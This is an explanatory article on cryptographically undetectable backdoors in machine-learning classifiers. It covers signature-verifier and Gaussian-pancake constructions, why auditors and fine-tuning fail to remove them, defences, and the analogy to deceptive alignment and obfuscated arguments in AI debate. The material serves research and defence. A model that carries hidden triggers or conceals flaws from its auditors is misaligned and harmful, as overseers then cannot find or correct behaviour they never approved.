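# Provably undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models and what they show about hidden flaws

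## What undetectable backdoors and obfuscated arguments are

An undetectable backdoor is a hidden mechanism in a machine-learning model that lets whoever holds a certain secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Nobody without the secret can tell, in any feasible amount of computing time, whether the mechanism is there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defined "undetectable", a word researchers had used loosely for some years, and proved that a dishonest trainer can build such models if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

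The paper's example is a bank that wants a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to decide on loans. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "deny". The bank pays an outside firm, which the paper names Snoogle, to train it. The bank then tests the model on held-out data, meaning ordinary applications that weren't used in training, and it does as well as Snoogle promised. Snoogle would find it hard to cheat on that test. But the test covers only typical applications, and Snoogle has built the model so that a tiny, specific change to any application turns a denial into an approval. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells a rejected customer to ask for, say, $25,013 instead of $25,000, and the bank sees nothing unusual in the application or the approval.

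Whether the bank could have run a better test depends on what it can see and how much computing it can do. The definitions below specify both.

### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

Before 2022, work on backdoors went in cycles. One group published an attack, another published a detector that caught it, and a third found an attack that the detector missed. "Undetectable" meant that existing detectors had failed. Proving anything stronger requires a fixed standard of comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues use an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples from some data distribution and returns a classifier h. The classifier maps every input to +1 or −1 (approve or deny, for the bank).

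A backdoor then consists of two more algorithms. Backdoor does the same job as Train, in that it takes the same data and returns a classifier, h̃, but it also returns a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes an input x together with the key and returns a new input x′ that satisfies

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The altered input x′ lies within a small distance γ of the original input x, and the classifier gives it the opposite answer. Either the altered input or the alteration itself can be called the trigger. Snoogle runs Backdoor once, delivers the classifier h̃, keeps the key, and runs Activate for each paying customer. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key holder can also choose whether to push the output towards −1 or 1.

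The last condition makes the backdoor undetectable by requiring that the classifiers Backdoor produces look like those Train produces. Training is random (the initial weights are, for example), so two honest runs give different models, and an auditor has to determine which of two random procedures produced a given model. A backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, since measuring accuracy would otherwise reveal the backdoor, and triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs.

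The guarantee matters only if Train is a procedure that people would use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticize a 2024 construction as contrived because even its honest models have to contain scrambled circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) discusses a different problem with networks that have already been trained. Such a network has one fixed set of weights, and nobody can write down the distribution it came from, so it isn't obvious what "looks clean" should mean.

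### The guessing game

Cryptographers have a standard way to make "looks like" exact, which they call computational indistinguishability. It is easiest to picture as a game. A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads she runs Train, on tails she runs Backdoor, and either way she hands the resulting model to an auditor, who has to guess which it was. The auditor may know both algorithms down to the last line of code. He lacks only the key and the result of the toss. The technical name for an auditor in this game is a distinguisher, and his score is his advantage:

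| Pr[he answers "backdoored" when the model came from Backdoor] − Pr[he answers "backdoored" when it came from Train] |.

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives an advantage of 1. If an auditor flags 32% of backdoored models and 30% of honestly trained ones, his advantage is 0.02, and he wins the game 51% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable when every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a number that measures the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n. The definition is this strict because small advantages add up over many models. An auditor with an advantage of ε would be nearly certain whether the seller backdoors them after examining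 about 1/ε² models from that seller. An efficient auditor can examine only polynomially many, which is too few if ε is negligible.

What the auditor gets to see varies. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* ties the two main cases to two reasons for buying a model. A company with no machine-learning staff hands over its data, receives a finished model, and can only try inputs and look at the outputs. A backdoor that survives every efficient auditor of this sort is black-box undetectable. Another company knows exactly what network it wants and merely lacks the hardware, so it prescribes the architecture and the training procedure and then goes through the delivered weights. A backdoor that survives every efficient auditor who holds the complete description of the model, every weight and connection, is white-box undetectable. This is the stronger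 guarantee, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model on whatever inputs they like. (Goldwasser and colleagues define a much weaker version too, for auditors who see only averages over the data, such as the expected error. The bank's held-out test is a check of roughly that kind.)

Both of the main versions lean on a limit to the auditor's computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues drop the limit. They compare the distribution of honest models with the distribution of backdoored ones by total variation distance, which for probability densities ρ₀ and ρ₁ is

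½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx,

and which equals the best advantage that any auditor at all could reach, given unlimited time. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance, taken over full descriptions of the models, tends to zero as the models grow.

This guarantee is not strictly stronger than white-box undetectability, because "tends to zero" is a looser requirement than "negligible", and the construction in the 2026 paper relies on the difference. Its networks begin with a layer that compresses n inputs into m numbers, and the distance is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that achieves an edge of this order by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, which are slightly too small on average in a backdoored model. With a million inputs compressed to a hundred numbers, the edge is about one percent. No amount of computing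 can push it much higher, but it is still too large to meet the 2022 definition. The 2026 backdoor also differs from Snoogle's in that the key holder can alter any input in a way that would change an honest network's output but barely changes the backdoored network's.

### What a proof under an assumption gives

Nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that no efficient detector exists for the 2022 backdoors, and such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question. Goldwasser and colleagues instead give a reduction, which shows that anyone with such a detector could use it to solve another problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently.

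The white-box result uses another problem, continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The task is to tell whether a large set of points in a high-dimensional space comes from an ordinary Gaussian distribution, which looks like a round fuzzy cloud, or from a cloud with a hidden periodic pattern, a stack of thin parallel layers visible only along one secret direction. The backdoor goes into a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random Gaussian numbers that stay fixed during training. Snoogle can draw those weights from the layered cloud instead and keep the secret direction as its key. If an auditor could detect this efficiently, anyone with a CLWE problem could, after a little preparation, use the unidentified points as first-layer weights, train the rest of the network as usual, and give the model to the auditor. Ordinary Gaussian points would produce an honest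 model and layered points a backdoored one, so the auditor's answer would also answer the CLWE problem, with the same advantage over guessing.

Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues had already shown that an efficient algorithm for solving CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The encryption schemes that governments are adopting against quantum computers depend on lattice problems of this sort being hard. The black-box result, which Goldwasser and colleagues build from digital signatures, requires only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and practically all of cryptography depends on their existence.

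If the assumption holds, a reduction rules out every polynomial-time detector, including spectral analysis of the weights, a neural network trained to recognise backdoored networks, and methods nobody has invented yet. Bogdanov and colleagues' undetectability claim, by contrast, needs no assumption. They use lattice problems only to argue that a person without the key cannot produce the same effect.

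A reduction doesn't settle how hard detection is for a particular network of a particular size, because asymptotic statements only describe what happens as n grows. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 white-box construction with ordinary scientific Python libraries. Their networks had at most 128 inputs, with the secret spread over at most 40 of them, and they chose these sizes for computational convenience. None of their statistical tests could tell the backdoored models from clean ones, but they warn readers not to conclude that CLWE is hard at those dimensions. They compare it to factoring, which is hard in general even though any laptop can factor a small number. Designers of encryption schemes close the same gap by working out how much computation the best known attacks would need at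 a given key size. Collins and colleagues did not attempt this for the backdoor, so neither their work nor the theorem tells us how many machine-hours it would take to detect the backdoor in a real network.

The theorem also applies only to the training procedure it specifies, which uses a network with a single hidden layer of frozen random weights. Training a modern deep network adjusts every weight, which may erase whatever a dishonest trainer hid in the initial randomness.

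### Backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples

Slight changes to an input can fool a classifier, even one that was trained honestly and has no planted flaw. Inputs changed in this way are called adversarial examples. There is a geometric reason to expect them, because in d dimensions a random input tends to lie within a distance of about √d from the boundary between the classes. People have known about adversarial examples for a decade, so a sceptic could say that backdoors are nothing new.

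Goldwasser and colleagues answer that planted triggers differ from natural adversarial examples. The changes are far smaller, around d^ε for some small ε rather than √d. With 10,000 input coordinates, √d is 100, while d^0.1 is about 2.5. Using a planted trigger requires the key, whereas anyone clever enough to find a natural weakness can exploit it. Planted triggers can also exist where natural adversarial examples don't. If a training method that guarantees classifiers with no adversarial examples has an undetectable backdoor, a cheat can use it to produce a classifier in which every input has a trigger close by, and no efficient auditor can tell that classifier from an honest one. An efficient test that correctly certified robustness would pass the honest classifiers and fail the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. This is a serious obstacle to inspecting a finished model and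 certifying that it is robust.

The definition of an undetectable backdoor does not guarantee that the key gives its holder an advantage, a gap that took some years to surface. Bogdanov and colleagues measure backdoor strength, which is how much better the key holder can do at producing adversarial inputs than an efficient outsider without the key. A strength above 1 means the key gives a real advantage. They report a strength below 1 for the 2022 CLWE construction, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider can therefore efficiently find better adversarial inputs than the key holder gets from the key. The undetectability proof still holds, but Snoogle would not be the only possible supplier of cleaned profiles, at least with this construction. In the signature-based construction, an outsider cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from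 the original, so only the key holder can find the planted triggers.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Research on supervising AI systems also deals with the worry that one party can plant a flaw another cannot find. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for people to get reliable answers to questions they cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In their toy example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about every destination, because each debater has a reason to bring up the fact that defeats the other's case.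 The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

Debaters have to break longer arguments into pieces. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. If her total is wrong, then her count for the lower or upper half of the range must also be wrong. Bob points to the bad half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until the judge has only a single number to check. The procedure works if Bob can always tell which half is bad. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, called an obfuscated argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the simplest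 version, in which exactly one of many sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can only guess. With a hundred sub-claims, he is right one time in a hundred. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still lists the problem as a limitation of the original scheme, because finding the flawed piece may take far more computation than producing the pieces did, which is a serious obstacle for debaters with limited computing power.

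For some kinds of model, the 2022 proofs show that a capable adversary can hide a flaw with little computation while finding it is infeasible for everyone else, if the assumptions hold and the sizes are large enough. Whether a theorem about networks tells us anything about arguments is a separate question. The two cases are clearly similar, but they also clearly differ in who can find the flaw. Snoogle knows where its flaw is because it holds the key. In an obfuscated argument, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines it, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it, not even the one who made the argument.

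## Backdoors hidden from auditors who can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the bank can only query Snoogle's classifier, Snoogle can backdoor any classifier by attaching one extra circuit to the finished model. This requires no training data or retraining. If Snoogle runs the model on its own servers, the extra circuit can be a few lines of ordinary code. If it has to deliver a neural network, it can build the circuit out of neurons, because neurons with a step-shaped response can compute AND, OR and NOT, which are enough to build any digital circuit.

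### A checksum beside the classifier

The simplest version uses a checksum, a fixed arithmetic test that an input passes or fails. Snoogle divides the input's coordinates into n groups and draws a secret string v of n random bits. For each group, the circuit counts the coordinates that are zero or positive and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The input passes if the n recorded bits match v.

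A switch at the end of the network outputs the original classifier's answer if an input fails the check, and the sign of one particular coordinate if it passes. Whoever prepared a passing input has therefore also chosen the answer. Snoogle can easily prepare one. It sets the sign of that coordinate, then flips the sign of one other number in each group whose bit is wrong. This takes at most n + 1 flips, and no number changes in size. Snoogle can keep the change slight by picking the smallest number in each group.

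If n = 128, an input that Snoogle hasn't prepared passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, because v is random. An auditor who sends 2⁴⁰ random queries (about a trillion, or nearly 13 days at a million a second) hits the backdoor with a probability of about 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or roughly 3 in a billion billion billion. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because until one passes, every answer is the same as the clean model's, and the auditor learns only that v isn't one of the few strings already tried. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either if the number of queries is limited, so a checksum needs no cryptographic assumption to hide the backdoor from an auditor who can only query the model.

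The scheme fails if the weights or enough triggers leak. Someone who has the weights can read v from them and make new triggers. Someone who has three triggers can combine their sign patterns into a fourth, with a 1 wherever an odd number of the three have a 1. The new pattern also passes the test, because the bits in each group add up to vᵢ + vᵢ + vᵢ, which equals vᵢ modulo 2. With about as many triggers as the input has coordinates, a customer could work out the whole test and compete with Snoogle.

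### What signatures add

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by replacing the checksum with a digital signature, the device that lets a phone check that a software update really comes from its manufacturer. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Gen produces two keys, a signing key sk, which the owner keeps secret, and a verification key vk, which anyone may have.
- Sign takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ, a string of bits that depends on both.
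- Verify takes vk, m and σ and either accepts or rejects.

Security is again defined by a game. A forger gets vk and may ask the owner to sign any messages he likes, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures. He wins if he produces a pair (m, σ) that Verify accepts and that the owner never gave him. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has a negligible chance of winning. "Strongly" means that a different signature on a message the owner has already signed also counts as a win. John Rompel proved in 1990 that one-way functions are enough to build secure signatures, so the black-box result needs no stronger assumption.

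For the backdoor, Snoogle treats each input as a message with a candidate signature attached. It splits the input into three parts: w, which is nearly all of it, a single bit y, and a final stretch σ as long as a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

where h is the original classifier. In an ordinary input the final stretch holds whatever the data happen to contain, Verify rejects it, and h decides. To make a trigger, Snoogle leaves w alone, sets y to 0 or 1 depending on the answer it wants, signs (w, y) with sk, and writes the signature over the final stretch. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits of the input change.

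The input must have room to hide the signature. A signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme has 512 bits, far more than a loan form with five short fields could hide. If the trigger were only the last three digits of the requested amount, the bank could find it by trying a thousand amounts, so a request for $25,013 is a simplified stand-in for changes to a much longer record. Photographs have enough room, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and hiding one bit of the signature in each of 512 numbers would use about a third of one percent of them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) adapts the construction to image classifiers by hiding the message and signature in the pixels' least significant bits.

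### Why queries cannot find it

The proof that no efficient auditor can find the backdoor by querying shows that any successful auditor could be used to forge signatures. Suppose a forger has someone else's verification key, vk, but not the signing key. He trains a classifier himself, attaches a verifier containing vk, and lets the auditor query the result. He can answer every query because answering requires no key other than vk. He also runs Verify on each query as it arrives. If one passes, he has a valid signature that he never requested from the owner, which counts as a forgery.

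Until one of the auditor's queries contains a valid signature, he gets the same answers that he would get from a clean model. His advantage in telling the two models apart is therefore at most the chance that this happens. A forger who used an auditor with an advantage of 0.01 would succeed at least one time in a hundred. That rate is far from negligible, so nobody can achieve it if the signature scheme is secure.

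The argument does not depend on the data, the architecture or the training method, so the theorem covers every training procedure. The argument also implies that triggers are rare among real applications, since otherwise someone could forge signatures by collecting applications.

### Why one trigger does not lead to another

The checksum already hides the backdoor from auditors who can only query the model. Signatures add protection once triggers start to circulate. Each signature depends on the w it came with, so copying the altered bits from one customer's application into another's won't activate the backdoor.

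Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers. Both have the backdoored model, but only the first can get triggers from Snoogle for any inputs he chooses. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with access to triggers, some attacker without it succeeds almost as often, with only a negligible difference. The first attacker may not submit a trigger he got from Snoogle, because he could then succeed just by pairing it with a nearby ordinary input.

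In the proof, an attacker without triggers simulates Snoogle. He generates a key pair and swaps his verification key into the model. Because he holds the matching signing key, he can run the customer's strategy and supply every trigger it requests. If the strategy produced a trigger with a new valid signature, that would be a forgery. Strong unforgeability rules this out, even if the new signature is for the same message as a bought trigger. Anything the strategy does produce must therefore come from an ordinary weakness of the classifier, and it works just as well on the original model.

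The definition has to be comparative because the classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can exploit. Snoogle's other backdoor, which is invisible in the weights, is easy to replicate. It is triggered by adding the same secret vector to any input, so a customer who compares one application before and after the change can recover the vector.

### What the planter pays, and whether fine-tuning removes it

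Snoogle pays for one key pair, one verification circuit, and one signature per customer. The circuit can be shallow. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one for a signature scheme based on lattices, in which verifying means checking a list of equations of the form

m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q),

where the matrices Aᵢ and the numbers yᵢ make up the verification key. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature. The second adds up the products with suitable weights, subtracts yᵢ, and feeds each result into a sine wave that is zero exactly when the equation holds. The third layer turns values near zero into 1 and all others into 0, and the fourth checks that every equation came out as 1. A classifier with four or more layers gets no deeper when Snoogle adds this alongside it. It does get wider. A message and a signature of 1,000 bits each need a million products,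 which is little next to a large modern network but would dwarf a simple loan classifier.

The backdoor generally survives if the bank fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on the bank's own data. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to it would alter the output on the training data. The verifier rejects all of that data, and if its last unit is a ReLU (a unit that outputs max(0, x)) or a step function, its output stays flat at zero on everything it rejects. The gradient for the verifier's weights is then zero, so fine-tuning changes the classifier but not the backdoor. This argument assumes that the bank's data contain no triggers, because only Snoogle can make them. The assumption would fail if the bank fine-tuned on old applications that included those of Snoogle's customers.

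Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, that any network N can be rewritten as a network N′ that computes the same function, is about three times the size and one layer deeper, and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. N′ contains three copies of N and an extra neuron that outputs their majority answer. Changing any single weight inside a copy, by any amount, can affect only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the extra neuron also have no effect, because it compares the sum of the three answers with 1.5, and any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result as long as the copies agree. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero, and gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, doesn't move any of them.

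This trick is less useful to someone planting a backdoor than it sounds. It works because the copies cast yes-or-no votes, so networks that pass on graded scores, as most trainable ones do, would need changing first. A client who fine-tunes the resulting network will also notice no change, whatever data he uses, and may well ask why. The theorem covers only gradient descent, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives if someone alters many weights at once or trains a new network to imitate the old one's answers. The plain signature circuit is probably the better choice for Snoogle, since the rest of the network still learns normally.

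### Inputs that are not bits

The forgery argument applies to strings of bits, but neural networks compute with real numbers, and an auditor can send 0.37 where the verifier expects a 0 or a 1. Goldwasser and colleagues deal with this by rounding each number to a bit, for example by taking its sign. Every input then corresponds to a string of bits, and any input the verifier accepts is a genuine forgery. But sharp rounding needs neurons that jump from 0 to 1, which a network made only of ReLUs can't do because its output varies continuously with its input.

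*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong in that gap. The researchers studied block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks with a secret key. They found that if a block cipher is written as a ReLU network in the natural way, an attacker can break it by sending numbers that aren't bits. Their attack on the full AES-128 cipher worked every time they tried it. They then designed a protection that adds a constant number of layers and a modest number of neurons, and proved it secure for exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (September 2026), Kim and Lee recovered the first round key (the part of the key schedule that AES applies first) from the protected version with 128 chosen queries. They used an input value that the protection fails to round to a bit, and found such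 a value in all four number formats they tried, from 16 to 64 bits. Forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks the attack, but it isn't yet known whether the whole construction is secure in finite precision.

These attacks steal a secret key stored in the network, but Snoogle's network holds only a verification key, which was never secret. The risk for Snoogle is that a ReLU verifier accepts a fractional input without a valid signature. The forgery proof rules this out only if the rounding is sound in the arithmetic the machine uses. If Snoogle hosts the model, it can avoid the problem by checking signatures in ordinary code.

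### Noticing a flaw and triggering it

A bank that can inspect the delivered network's weights is in a much better position than one that can only query it. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier from someone who reads the weights. In their lattice version, an inspector would find sine and step units that normal training wouldn't produce, fixed weights that encode a public key, and a connection that overrides the classifier's output. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes from a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, states that anyone with the weights could inspect the embedded circuit directly.

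An inspector who can read the weights still can't trigger the backdoor. He has the verification key, but an unforgeable signature scheme stays secure even against forgers who have that key. He may know which neurons make up the verifier, and that they can force either answer, yet be unable to produce one input that makes them do so. Two properties therefore need to be distinguished. A flaw is *unelicitable* if nobody without the secret can feasibly find an input that makes it show. It is *unnoticeable* if nobody without the secret can feasibly tell that it is there. The two are equivalent for an auditor who can only query the model, since he can notice a flaw only by making it show. For an inspector with the weights, the signature backdoor is unelicitable but, as built, fairly easy to notice.

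People commonly test models by searching for inputs that produce bad behaviour, often with the help of the weights. On this network, no feasible search of that kind will find a planted trigger, so a clean result is no evidence of whether the network has a backdoor. Reading the network's structure might reveal the backdoor immediately.

Once the inspector has noticed the verifier, he doesn't need to trigger it. He can reject the model, remove the circuit, or leave it in place and monitor the inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static detection, which judges the model as a whole, from runtime detection, which judges whether the current input is a trigger. Runtime detection is simple here because the bank can extract the verification key from the weights, run Verify on every incoming application, and flag any that pass.

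Even a bank that can't find the verifier might disarm it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the last stretch of every input with zeros or random bits before the model sees it, which destroys any signature stored there. That works if the bank knows where the signature goes and can spare the data. Snoogle chooses the place, though, and could scatter the bits across the whole input. (Adding noise to the entire input is a more general defence, with limits of its own.)

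Finding a verifier doesn't prove bad intent. Ngo and colleagues use the same kind of circuit to show who owns a stolen model, give correct predictions only to authorised users, and trace leaked copies. An inspector who finds one has to work out what it makes the model do when it accepts an input.

Goldwasser and colleagues think someone could plausibly build the verifier so that it blends into a trained network, but they couldn't prove it. The obvious tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten forms of two equal-sized programs that compute the same function. This isn't enough by itself, because a clean classifier and a backdoored one compute different functions, even if they differ only on inputs that nobody without the key can find, and because honest training doesn't produce obfuscated networks. Obfuscation might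 make the verifier harder to remove without ruining the classifier and still leave it obvious that someone had scrambled the network. In 2022 they left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

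## Backdoors hidden from auditors who can read every weight

An auditor who reads the weights can spot a signature verifier because honest training never produces one. To fool this auditor, Snoogle has to deliver weights that honest training could have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to do this with training methods that begin by drawing a large block of random numbers and never change them. The auditor expects those numbers to look random, so Snoogle can replace them with numbers that look random to everyone but Snoogle.

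### Learning with random features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the method, Random Fourier Features, in 2007. It is a fast substitute for kernel methods, which classify a new input by measuring its similarity to the training examples and become slow when there are many of them. Rahimi and Recht instead turn each input into a long list of random wave measurements, called features, and fit a simple linear classifier to the list. For an input x made of D numbers, one feature is

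φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here g is a list of D weights, each drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The quantity ⟨g, x⟩ + b is a position on a wave, measured in cycles. At a whole number the wave is at its peak and the feature is 1, and half a cycle later it is −1. With m features, the classifier is

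h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)),

which means that it approves the loan if the weighted sum is positive. Training chooses only the final weights wᵢ. The random gᵢ and bᵢ stay as they were at the start. To match the kernel method within an error of ε, the theory requires about D/ε² features, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so 10,000 inputs and an error of 0.1 call for something like a million features.

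Snoogle uses the bank's data and fits the final weights by whatever method the bank prescribes. It changes only the distribution from which it draws the gᵢ. Defences that look for poisoned training data don't detect the backdoor because the data are clean. A fitting method that makes the linear layer provably robust doesn't help either, because the tampering happens before the features reach that layer.

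The bank could also demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Snoogle could supply a valid proof for a backdoored model, unless the bank also made it certify where the random numbers came from. Showing the bank the random numbers wouldn't expose the backdoor, because the theorem still holds when the auditor has them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out a similar problem in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in a US government standard. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable.

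### Flipping every feature at once

Snoogle needs a replacement distribution that passes for Gaussian and also lets it reverse the classifier's answer. The reversal works because shifting a cosine by half a cycle changes only its sign. Snoogle therefore wants a secret vector k, the backdoor key, for which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a half-integer (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on) for every feature. To make a trigger, it adds k to the input.

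Take a toy network with four inputs and a key that touches the first and third:

- x = (0.40, −0.20, 0.50, 0.10)
- g = (0.95, −0.30, 0.20, 1.10), with b = 0.50
- k = (2, 0, −2, 0)

For the original input, ⟨g, x⟩ = 0.38 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.65. Adding b gives 1.15 cycles, and cos(2π × 1.15) = 0.588. The key adds ⟨g, k⟩ = 1.90 − 0.40 = 1.5 cycles, so the triggered input (2.40, −0.20, −1.50, 0.10) gives 2.65 cycles, and cos(2π × 2.65) = −0.588.

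Another feature might have −0.45 and 0.80 as its first and third weights. The key shifts it by −2.5 cycles, which also flips its sign. Honest random weights would give shifts of any size. For example, a shift of 1.1 cycles would take the feature above from 0.588 to 0.

If every feature changes sign, so does the weighted sum, whatever the final weights are. A score of −0.37 becomes 0.37, and a denial becomes an approval. Snoogle can therefore fix the key before training starts. This works because the formula has no constant term. The key would not reverse a constant term, so some answers would stay the same. Adding the key a second time brings each feature's total shift to a whole number of cycles, which restores the original answer.

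In the real construction the shifts are only approximately half-integers. If the shift above were 1.502 instead of 1.5, the feature would become −0.578 instead of −0.588. Goldwasser and colleagues scale the final weights to have a total length of 1, so the error in the score is at most √m times the largest error in a feature. With 10,000 features, each off by at most 0.00001, the score is off by at most 0.001, so the answer flips whenever the original score was more than 0.001 from zero. Their proof assumes that the scores of valid inputs are at least some minimum distance from zero. Inputs with scores closer to zero are already close to the other class, and Snoogle can push them into it with standard techniques for finding adversarial examples.

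The key is also easy to steal, because subtracting a single input from its triggered version gives k. The bank may well have such a pair if it turned down an application and the customer sent in a "cleaned" version a week later. It can then prove the fraud by computing ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for each feature. For a vector unrelated to the weights, this product would fall within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2% of the time, so the chance that it does so for ten given features is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

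The input must also remain plausible after k is added. Collins and colleagues note that the construction assumes inputs are continuous quantities that still mean something after the change. That assumption fits sensor readings better than a loan form that asks for the number of dependants. If the key changes 100 inputs and the bank rounds each to the nearest whole unit, the rounding errors shift a typical feature by about three cycles, which disables the backdoor. Rounding to the nearest hundredth shifts it by only about 0.03 cycles, so the backdoor still works.

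### A cloud with hidden layers

The gᵢ must still look like ordinary Gaussian vectors, and this is where CLWE comes in. Bruna, Regev and colleagues, in *Continuous LWE*, defined it as a continuous counterpart of learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in lattice-based encryption. In CLWE, an algorithm receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers. Either every z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y, or

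z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1), with e drawn from N(0, β²).

The secret s is a vector of length 1. To compute z, one multiplies y's component along s by γ, adds a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation β, and keeps only the fractional part ("mod 1"). The algorithm has to decide which kind of pairs it has. The hardness theorem applies when γ is at least 2√d and at most some fixed power of d. The noise may shrink as d grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/d. Snoogle still works with this noise because its features need only be close to half-integer shifts.

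Snoogle has no use for pairs, so it keeps only those vectors y whose z is very close to ½ and throws the z values away. For the vectors that remain, γ⟨y, s⟩ is almost a half-integer. Setting k = γs gives the key its required property. (The original work used z close to 0, which would shift the cosine by whole cycles and change nothing.) Along the secret direction, the position t = ⟨y, s⟩ of these vectors has a density proportional to

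e^(−t²/2) · Σⱼ exp(−(j + ½ − γt)² / (2β²)),

where j runs over all the integers. This is the usual bell curve cut into thin bands, 1/γ apart and roughly β/γ thick. If d is 100, γ can be 20, so the bands are 0.05 apart and about 40 of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre. With β = 0.01 each band is only about 0.0005 thick. In the other 99 directions the cloud is an ordinary Gaussian. Researchers call these stacked layers "Gaussian pancakes".

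A key that changed every input coordinate would be easy to notice, so Snoogle hides a small pancake problem inside a larger network. It picks d of the network's D input coordinates at random, uses the layered vectors for the weights on those coordinates, and fills in the remaining weights with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is zero outside the chosen coordinates. Its length is γ, which is 2√d at the smallest setting the theorem permits, and a trigger lies that far from the original input. With D = 10,000 and d = 100, a trigger changes 1% of the coordinates and lies at a distance of 20.

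Goldwasser and colleagues let d be any fixed power of D, such as √D or D^(1/10), so they can make the change as small as they like relative to √D. But the security proof relies on d, not D, so making the trigger less noticeable weakens the guarantee that the backdoor is hidden. If a network had 10,000 inputs and the key touched only ten of them, the proof would be based on lattices in about ten dimensions, where the problems assumed to be hard are easy. The backdoor might still be awkward to detect, since the auditor wouldn't know which ten inputs to examine, but the theorem would give Snoogle no useful assurance.

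### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

To solve CLWE with a backdoor detector, a solver must first turn the unidentified pairs into first-layer weights. The solver keeps only the vectors whose z is close to ½. If z was pure noise, these vectors are still ordinary Gaussians. Otherwise, they follow the pancake distribution. The solver then pads the vectors with extra Gaussian coordinates to match the width of the network's input. Neither step requires the secret direction.

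Bruna and colleagues' link between CLWE and lattices covers two problems:

- GapSVP, which is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is below a given length or longer than that length by some polynomial factor.
- SIVP, which is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are all nearly as short as possible.

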